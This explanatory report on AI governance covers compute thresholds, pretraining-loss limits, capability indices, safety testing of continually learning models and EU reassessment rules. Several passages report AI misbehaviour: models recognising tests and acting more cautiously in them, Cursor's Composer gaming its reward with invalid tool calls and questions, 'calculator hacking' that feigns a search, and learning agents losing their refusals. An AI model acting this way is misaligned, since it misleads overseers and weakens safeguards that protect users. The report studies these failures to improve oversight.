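Extra inference can do the same. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists four techniques that let a developer keep a model's capabilities while using less training compute: extra inference, fine-tuning, reusing an existing model and expanding a smaller one.

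The simplest way to trade inference for training is to let a model try many times. Suppose a model finds a working exploit for a software flaw on 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

The attacker can run each exploit to see whether it works, so failed attempts waste only compute. Without the extra attempts, getting from 5% to 92% might have taken a much larger training run. Extra attempts help less when answers are hard to check, since someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen can't easily try fifty versions.

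Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the consequences of extra inference depend on who uses it. If customers use it when they run the model, training thresholds could become ineffective, because a model below the threshold could match one above it. The model's capability would then depend on how much each customer was willing to pay. Developers can also use inference during training, by letting a model reason at length and then training it to reach the same answers more directly. A law could count this computation because it takes place before release. Ord finds the effects of this use harder to predict, because a developer could repeat the cycle and get a form of rapid self-improvement.

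### A fixed line and a moving frontier

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. The number of years until it takes only 10^25 is:

t = ln 10 ÷ ln r

If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. If it improves threefold a year, this takes about 25 months. A developer could then match the capability of a model trained at California's threshold with a tenth of the compute, and would soon fall below the EU's threshold as well.

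Meanwhile, larger budgets and cheaper chips are pushing more models over the compute thresholds. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both are 90% intervals). A large developer trains several models a year, so these models wouldn't come from hundreds of companies, but there would still be far more of them than the handful legislators had in mind. The forecast could be too high if other companies have also learned to get more from smaller training runs.

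Governments can update the number, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year. But a threshold has two purposes, and one is a reason to raise the number while the other is a reason to lower it.

A compute threshold has to fall over time to keep catching models with a given dangerous capability, because developers learn to reach that capability with less compute. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Keeping the burden on a few leading companies would instead require raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year. That rule would be much easier to administer, but it would exempt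 new models with today's frontier capabilities once they could be trained with less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest run.

Updating a compute threshold also works best when efficiency improves gradually. Epoch AI thinks updates could be enough if only pre-training algorithms were improving, but not while developers keep adding new kinds of training. A sudden thousandfold gain in efficiency would be much harder to handle. To cover a system that efficient, a legislature would have to set the threshold at or below 10^23 FLOP, which would also cover GPT-3 and many similar models that hardly anyone now considers dangerous.

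### When training doesn't end

A system that keeps learning has no final total. Using the estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, a model with 10^11 active parameters that learns from 10^12 tokens a day uses:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP a day

A model that learned from a trillion tokens a day after release, or 10,000 from each of 100 million users, would reach 10^25 FLOP of training compute in 17 days. If the developer kept only the most useful 1%, the model would learn from 10^10 tokens a day and take about four and a half years to reach the same total. Two services that look identical to their users could therefore differ a hundredfold in how much compute they use each day for training.

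The shared learner was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before release, so it is above every threshold from the start. The running total matters more for a model that starts just below a threshold. If a company released a model of this size after 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, it would cross the EU's threshold on its second day at the higher rate, or after about five and a half months at the lower one. The crossing would not mark any particular change in the model. It might have learned a dangerous skill a month earlier, or it might have learned only harmless things, such as how its customers like their emails written.

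The operations used in nightly updates probably count toward California's training compute total, which includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The updates look like fine-tuning, and the developer built the process that makes them.

The EU's rules are less clear on whether learning after deployment counts toward the compute total. A recital in the AI Act describes the total as covering work to improve the model "prior to deployment", which suggests that later learning doesn't count. But the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release, so a company with a shared learner could argue either way.

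The local learner is more of a problem because California's law counts the compute a developer uses to train and modify a model, and here the owners make the changes. Ten thousand owners could together use an enormous amount of compute without adding anything to the developer's total. Each owner's training would fall far below the legal thresholds, including the EU's separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, which is a third of the original compute.

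### Counting everything a company uses

Regulators could instead add up all the compute a company uses. This fits Kaplan's account of where compute still matters, because a company that keeps every training run below 10^26 operations may use far more than that on experiments and synthetic data.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a company could account for its compute. It would record every job on its chips in a database, including the chip-hours, chip type, user, model and data. It would then classify each job as capabilities research or something else and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat.

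It is also hard to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting all of an AI company's work would be the simplest rule and the hardest to evade. They prefer a narrower definition that lets companies use their remaining compute for safety work and for serving customers. In doubtful cases, they would rather count too much than too little.

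Both proposals are designed to slow down companies that regulators already know about, and total compute is much less useful for finding new ones. The inventor of the efficient system might use a hundred times as much compute on failed experiments as on the final run, for a total of about 10^25 FLOP, which could be enough to attract attention. But anyone who then copied the published method would need only the 10^23 FLOP for the final run.

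California may come to rely less on compute. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Pretraining loss as a limit

Some people at the leading companies would rather measure the model itself than the compute used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining.

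If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss for a whole text is the average over all its tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.69 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 50%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it gives the same information.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki says to expect further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale, though he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

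OpenAI may soon reach a loss of 0.70. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the company's loss figures for 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI code kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 per year since then. An unreleased model from November had already reached 0.732, according to 机器之心. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model.

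A big advantage of loss over training compute is that it doesn't become outdated as algorithms grow more efficient. If someone trained an excellent language model with 10^23 FLOP, measuring its loss would show how good it was, just as it would for a model trained with more compute. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it gives some warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

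Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it would make a poor limit. Loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's own models show. The scores below are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
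|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern in Anthropic's models, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss therefore gives a rough minimum for a model's capability but no maximum. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

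Developers could also make a model's pretraining loss look worse without making the product worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so developers would give up almost nothing by doing this. Making a model look weaker on a broad set of benchmarks is harder, because the company has to either release a weaker product or lie about the results.

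Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, Haiku 5.5, its smallest recent model, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, while Fable 5.2, its largest, scored 2.67. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan accepts, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested. Pachocki worries about the opposite, that better pre-training lets models do more reasoning where monitors can't see it. Both companies have found some evidence of this.

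Different companies' losses are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.54 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would also have to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI uses its own code for this and Anthropic uses its own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

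More fundamentally, pretraining loss assumes even more about a system's design than training compute does. In principle, someone can count the operations that any program performs on a chip. But pretraining loss exists only if the system has a separate pretraining phase and assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Text-diffusion models, which revise a whole passage at once instead of predicting the next token, already fit the measure badly. A brain-like system that learned by acting in the world might not produce a comparable number.

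Training compute stops being a suitable measure of risk even for a language model if the model keeps learning. Its original loss would soon be out of date, and a new measurement could easily mislead. For example, after a month of legal work, the model might be much better at law but slightly worse at predicting computer code.

### Capability indices

An index based on tests avoids most of these problems because it doesn't matter how the system works, as long as it can answer the questions. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one built with the method of Ho and colleagues, who gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

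expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The calculation needs no information about training compute.

A legal limit could use such an index, and Kaplan would include one in a broader scheme. Under that scheme, developers would keep using loss as an early warning, test whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to have such evaluators.

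The main convenience of a compute threshold, though, is that developers can apply it before training a model. They can't know a model's index score until they have trained it, and by then they may already be using it internally. The score also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. A model that is mediocre at most things but exceptionally good at designing viruses could have a low overall score, which is why safety laws and company frameworks name particular dangers.

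Epoch AI also concentrates its testing on frontier models and has less complete results for smaller ones, such as those trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The efficient system would be among these smaller models, so an index could identify it only if someone first had a reason to test it.

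## Safety tests of a model that stays fixed

A capability evaluation doesn't depend on how much compute a developer used, but it does depend on the model staying the same afterwards.

Pacchiardi and colleagues call this property of frozen models "temporal and user invariance". Because of it, testing is a kind of sampling. If a model gives dangerous help with a fraction p of some type of request, the chance that testers see no failures in n independent attempts is:

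(1 − p)^n

If a model helps with a fraction p of harmful requests, the chance that it refuses all n requests in a random sample is about 5% when p equals 3/n. So if a model refuses all of 3,000 randomly sampled requests for help with a cyberattack, testers can be about 95% confident that it would help with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of the same type. They can't extend this conclusion to types of request they didn't sample, and an attacker will look for those types.

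Passing a test of ability is also stronger evidence than failing one. A model that completes a difficult cyberattack in a test can certainly do it, but one that fails may only have had poor instructions or too little time. Testers partly compensate by examining versions without safety training and versions they have fine-tuned themselves, to see what a determined user could get the model to do. Even so, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite test of any architecture can by itself rule out an attacker who keeps access to the system and waits until testing is over.

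### What users add to a frozen model

What people can do with a model changes over time, even if its weights stay the same. Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't come from the base model "non-model gains", and describe three that matter now.

Inference gain comes from using more compute on each answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has only about 4 billion parameters, but it performed about as well as larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini on its high setting, when researchers used recursive self-aggregation. In this technique, a model repeatedly combines several of its own attempts into better ones. A tester who gave the small model only one attempt per question would have badly underestimated its abilities.

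Systems gain comes from the software around the model, often called scaffolding. Google's Big Sleep connects a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers didn't know about. Chinese state-sponsored attackers also built a complex system of this kind around Claude Code in autumn 2025.

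Asset gain comes from something the developer and testers don't have, such as classified data or special hardware. In Goemans and colleagues' main example, which is hypothetical, a government combines a model with secret weapons protocols and unlocks abilities that no outside test would have found. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Few organisations hold such assets, so this gain affects fewer users than the other two.

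One objection is that the base model still limits what a system can do. Big Sleep and most other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, so testing the strongest models should still reveal the worst that anyone can do. Goemans and colleagues accept that the greatest capabilities may remain at the frontier, but reply that as cheap improvements reach more people, more of them become able to cause serious harm. This is a good reason to worry about weaker models, which testers examine less thoroughly. Tests of the strongest models are still useful, provided the testers use the best tools available.

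Developers are therefore increasingly testing what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is narrower than testing its maximum ability. The results can go out of date even if the weights stay the same, because anyone can copy a good scaffold once its design is public.

Freezing a model can also make it less safe in ordinary use. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that a fixed policy (a rule for choosing actions) either degrades as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both are risky. A coding assistant frozen in January might keep recommending a library after someone finds a security hole in it in March. The argument is stronger for everyday reliability than for catastrophic misuse, because going out of date doesn't make a model better at designing pathogens.

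### A coding assistant that keeps learning

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, describes what would happen to test results if a model did learn in use. He imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, has limited ability to exploit known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Barez considers three things that could go wrong over the next six months.

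CodeBot could become more dangerous by learning from legitimate users. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it every day, so it gets better at exploiting them, though nobody intended this. The testers found that its ability was limited, but that is no longer true.

It could also stop refusing. Users sometimes object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and most are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns to give in to these objections. The feedback can't correct this, because a criminal who gets working malware is satisfied too. If 1,000 people object and 20 of them are lying, all 1,000 would reward CodeBot for complying.

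Finally, CodeBot could learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Frozen models can already recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or tests. The model labelled at least 98.9% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

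Barez adds that frequent testing could make this worse, because the model also learns from the tests. Testers can avoid most of that by testing a copy of the current weights with learning switched off, then deleting the copy. The copy could still recognise the test, but the system in use wouldn't learn from it.

The second scenario is possible because a model's refusals depend on the same weights as its skills. Barez writes that there is "no firewall" between them, so the catastrophic forgetting that damages old skills can also damage safety training. He adds that someone can delete a harmful document from a stored memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A developer who has kept an earlier checkpoint can restore it, but the model then loses everything useful it has learned since.

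### Evidence from fine-tuning and memory

CodeBot is imaginary, and real examples are scarce. Wilf-Townsend noted in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no AI lab had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. Most of the evidence about such systems therefore comes from fine-tuning experiments, where researchers choose the training data, and from systems that learn through their context or stored memories.

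According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can compromise a model's safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly weakens it too. One explanation, which *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites, is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, so a small change to how it starts can undo a lot of training.

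*SafeAnchor* also points out that existing defences deal with a single round of fine-tuning, while a system that learns continuously goes through many. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as an ordinary case of forgetting and tests the standard continual-learning remedies on it. If that is right, developers could preserve safety training in much the same way as they preserve a model's other abilities, such as its French.

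*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiments on systems that learn from their own activity. In one, models trained themselves by inventing and solving coding problems. The researchers ran 200 steps of this on two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety every 10 steps. Safety fell gradually throughout, although the models were only practising programming. Some of the models in these experiments were base models, which have had little safety training, so a commercial chatbot might behave differently. In another experiment, an agent that operates a computer learned from its own failures. It lost its tendency to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites.

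Memory alone can have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. They then put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Fewer than half of the requests it no longer refused ended in a successful attack, but that is still a very large change for a system with unchanged weights. Being able to delete a bad memory is less reassuring if each note, read separately, looks like harmless programming advice.

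The researchers also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory made a bad shortcut look successful. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models took the bad shortcut in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the memories to tempt the models, so this figure doesn't estimate how often it would happen in practice.

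Learning can also make a system safer. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes agents that turn experience of unsafe situations into explicit safety rules, and later into training for a separate guard model. Over a stream of 1,024 tasks, the method reduced unsafe outcomes by about 10% compared with the best rival method, and the agents completed more of their tasks. The rival also learned from experience, so the result is evidence about how to design a learning system, not about whether learning is safer than keeping the model fixed. Still, *SafeCoEvo*'s agents received feedback about safety as well as task success, while the experiments that found a decline mostly let agents learn from task success alone.

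### Testing the paths a system could take

Pacchiardi and colleagues think evaluators should study how a learning system changes, as well as how it behaves on release day. They write z for the system's internal state, including its memories and weights. In slightly simplified notation, each step works like this:

output: y ~ p(· | z, x)

new state: z′ = f(z, x, y, r)

The system receives an input x and draws an output y from probabilities that depend on x and the system's current state z. It then gets feedback r, and its learning rule f produces the next state z′. In a frozen system, z′ always equals z.

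Nobody could evaluate z directly, because it may contain hundreds of billions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Psychologists face a similar problem with people, and describe them by fairly stable traits instead of by everything that has happened to them. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a "behavioural profile" that does this for AI systems. It covers what a system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities), such as how often it refuses or lies. The system's behaviour also depends on particular facts it has picked up, such as a password, and on the tools it can use, which general traits don't capture.

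As the system learns, its profile changes, sometimes in ways that are hard to predict from the training. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality, the model began mentioning goblins more often. Evaluators would like to know which profiles a system could develop, how likely each is, and how a particular copy's profile will change.

For the first of these, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose sandboxes in which evaluators put many copies of the system through long artificial histories. The evaluators could write the inputs themselves, which would let them try deliberate attacks. They could also simulate users who react to the system, or let the system choose some of its own tasks. At regular intervals they would pause learning, run ordinary capability and safety tests, and record the profile. For CodeBot, they might simulate a year's work with web developers, security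 researchers and criminals, and see when each group's copies started to write malware. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) proposes the same change of approach for robots, whose histories would also have to include changes to their bodies.

The sandbox records would then be used to train forecasting monitors. Each training example would contain the system's state at one time, the inputs that came next and the profile that evaluators measured afterwards. After release, a monitor would use a copy's current state and likely inputs to estimate its future profile, such as the probability that its refusal rate will fall below some level. It should also warn when a copy is becoming hard to predict. A simple version already exists for in-context learning. It is a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour will shift as evidence builds up in its context.

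Realistic histories would be hard to create. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post about agents based on language models, points out that evaluators can generate a memory bank of any size, but can't easily reproduce the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work. For example, a note from June may make sense only because of a mistake in April and an argument with a client in May. The post gives a more hopeful assessment of systems whose memories are readable text and whose behaviour can't drift far from the tested version, because people can inspect the memories and remove them if necessary.

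Rare outcomes would also take a lot of simulation to find. By the same 3/n rule, evaluators would need about 3,000 simulated histories to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that affects 1 copy in 1,000. If each history represented a year of use, that would be 3,000 simulated years. With 10,000 local learners in use, about ten owners would have a copy with that outcome.

### Small differences and hidden end states

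Forecasting monitors assume that similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. In a chaotic system they don't. Two states that start a tiny distance d apart separate exponentially, so that after time t the distance between them is roughly:

d × e^(λt)

The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value makes long-range forecasts nearly impossible. If differences double every week, a difference a million times too small to matter would become important after about 20 weeks, since 2^20 is about a million. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 10 weeks. Weather forecasters have this problem even though they understand the equations well.

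Nobody has shown that learning AI systems are chaotic in this sense. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible because the systems' update rules are complicated and far from linear. There is some evidence of a related problem. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes experiments in which researchers varied the weights of safety-trained models and found "safety basins", regions within which a model stays safe but at whose edge its safety suddenly collapses. A monitor that had only observed the model inside the basin would have no reason to predict the collapse.

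The other obstacle is that sandbox tests may miss some of a system's attractors, the end states it settles into once it gets near them. A Hopfield network, an early type of neural network, stores several patterns and settles into whichever is closest to its starting point, so someone who always started it near the same pattern would never discover the others. A learning assistant could similarly have an end state that ordinary use almost never leads to. Users could also make that state harder to leave. If they reward flattery, for instance, the system flatters them more and gets still more reward.

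Both obstacles are much easier to find than to rule out. Testers could discover extreme sensitivity from a single pair of diverging copies, or a bad end state from a single bad history. To show that neither exists, they would need to know every state the system could reach. An attacker needs to find only one route to a dangerous state, and the system may stay in that state long after the attack.

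Developers could choose learning rules that make these problems less likely. Under a "contractive" rule, for example, differences between copies shrink over time, so forecasts get easier. Developers could also limit how much a system learns before someone checks it, or pause and reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track it. These measures would probably make the product less adaptable, and adaptability was the reason for letting it learn. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not adopt such measures voluntarily.

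They also consider several reasons why their whole approach might be mistaken:

- Perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and hidden end states. They reply that nobody will know until evaluators have tried the approach on existing systems.
- Users can already build agents that the developer never tested. They agree, and see this as another reason to study how systems develop.
- Output filters might be enough. They expect filters to keep blocking clearly harmful answers, but to miss abilities and tendencies that the system has only recently acquired.
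- Testers already use fine-tuning and adversarial prompts to explore what a model might become. They reply that these tests ignore information about what is happening to particular copies in use.
- Evaluators of simpler learning systems just run all the tests again after every update. They think this is impossible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user.

The last reply is convincing for the local learner but not for the shared learner, because the shared learner has one update a night and a company could test each update.

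### Forecasting from real conversations

OpenAI has developed a method that could help with this, though the company designed it for frozen models. Williams and colleagues sample recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next reply. Automated graders check these replies for various kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate they find is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations to check the forecast.

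They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. OpenAI's existing method used "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the challenging prompts did so in 7, about what random guessing would achieve.

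The method did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on the researchers' main measure of accuracy. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between OpenAI's simulation software and its real service. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

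The method looks promising for the shared learner. Each evening the company could run the updated model on that day's conversations before releasing it in the morning. Using conversations only hours old should help, since the researchers suspect that more recent data would have improved their forecasts. Measuring a rate of 10 per 100,000 to within about 20% takes roughly 250,000 replies. At a thousand tokens each, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 2 × 10^20 FLOP to write them, about 1% of the compute for the night's training in the earlier example. Grading the replies could take many times more compute if the company used a reasoning model as the grader, as OpenAI did.

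But this would only forecast how tonight's version behaves tomorrow. The method generates only one reply, so it can't show how the system will change after a month of learning. In early experiments with frozen models, simulating several turns made little difference. Testing a learning system would require simulating users' reactions, the resulting update and users' reactions to the updated system, which is essentially Pacchiardi and colleagues' sandbox with more realistic starting points.

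The method also misses very rare failures. A sample of a million conversations probably won't contain something that happens once in ten million. The method measures how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, so the company would still need separate tests of whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

### One current version or thousands

The efficient system poses no new technical problem for testers, because its weights stay frozen. But someone would have to know to test it, and its developer might be one of thousands. If the US government's testing centre divided its whole $10 million budget equally among tests of 1,000 such developers' systems, it could spend $10,000 per developer.

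The shared learner has one current version, and its developer decides when to release the next. Cursor first updated its autocomplete model in much this way and now does the same with Composer, its coding model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests for regressions, and releases the new checkpoint if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

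Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties during training. Cursor used to discard training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing code. Cursor noticed from its monitoring that Composer was making fewer and fewer edits, and changed the reward. Real users make some kinds of cheating easier to notice because they complain when they don't get what they need, but they wouldn't complain about a model that had become too willing to help them.

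Nightly tests can also miss a slow decline. Suppose the shared learner starts out refusing 99% of dangerous requests and loses 0.1 percentage points every night. With 1,000 new test prompts a night, the random error in comparing two nights is about 0.4 points, which hides the nightly loss. After a month the refusal rate is 96%, and a comparison with the original model would show the drop clearly. Testers therefore need to keep the first checkpoint as a reference. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a self-driving car's route, keeps one for testing its updates and reports that three comparable driving benchmarks don't.

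A test can also be too strict. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which concerns robots and similar agents, points out that a check that rejects every update will have a perfect safety record while the system learns nothing. The paper recommends also counting the useful updates that a check rejects. A company under commercial pressure will notice those and may loosen the test. It could instead let a model learn continuously in-house and release snapshots only as often as it can test them thoroughly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible for the most powerful systems. Customers would then be using something close to an ordinary frozen model.

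The local learner has no single version to test. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory whose ordinary work gradually teaches its copy something about making weapons. The developer's original tests would still be accurate for the copy it shipped, and sandbox experiments might suggest how often copies go wrong, but neither would identify the copy that had learned about weapons.

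The owner could test it, but most owners know far less about AI than the developer does and would naturally check whether it still does its job. That isn't always enough. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) adapted small models to one task after another and found that task scores sometimes hid harmful changes. Comparing each model's outputs on a fixed set of reference texts revealed instability that the scores did not. Software could run this comparison automatically on every copy at little cost. It would show that a copy had changed, but someone would still have to find out whether the change was dangerous.

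Owners also have too little data for OpenAI's method. A small company with 10,000 conversations a year would expect only three or four cases of a fault as common as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. Pooling many owners' conversations wouldn't help much, because each owner would be talking to a different model.

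## When a changed system must be tested again

If test results go out of date when a model changes, someone has to decide which changes require new tests. Developers change their products constantly, whether by adjusting a filter, connecting a model to a web browser, retraining it on new data or replacing it altogether. Repeating every test after every change would be far too slow, but a rule that required new tests only after the largest changes would let an untested system keep an earlier version's approval.

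Rules can use five kinds of trigger for new tests, and many combine several.

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute added | Retest once new training reaches a third of the original compute | A small update that removes safeguards |
| Time elapsed | Retest every six months | A sudden change between two dates |
| Measured capability | Retest when a score on a hacking test passes a set level | Dangerous skills that the test doesn't cover |
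| Measured drift | Retest when answers differ too much from the tested version's | A rare but dangerous difference |
| Departure from a plan | Retest after any change the developer didn't describe in advance | Harm from a change that was in the plan |

Triggers based on compute or elapsed time are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A trigger based on capability is more closely related, but a company has to test the system to find out whether it needs further testing. The usual solution is to run simple automated tests often and more demanding tests only when the simple ones give worrying results.

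### Substantial modification in EU law

The AI Act's most detailed rule about changed systems applies to "high-risk" systems, a separate category from models with systemic risk. A system is classified as high-risk based on its use, for example in hiring, education or medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

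According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a later change to a system is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment. If another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

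In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the score applicants need to be shortlisted. The vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. Any of these could affect who gets an interview, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidance.

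Systems that keep learning don't need a new assessment for changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. A hiring system could therefore adjust its scoring every week without a new assessment, provided it stayed within the limits in the original risk assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may require reassessment, so a provider might need a new assessment after moving a model to different software, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

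The exemption gives providers a reason to write broad plans, because fewer later changes then count as unforeseen. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so the same company writes the plan, approves it and judges whether a later change falls outside it.

Reassessment is meant to take less work than the first assessment. Schnurr explains that under general EU product rules, a manufacturer needn't repeat tests of features that a modification didn't affect. Engineers can often identify those features in ordinary software, but they usually can't after a change to a neural network's weights, because the same weights contribute to many different skills.

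Even a planned change to one AI system can cause errors in another. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first system's vendor retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But a given score now corresponds to a different group of patients, so the ward system may set its alarms wrongly even though nobody has changed it.

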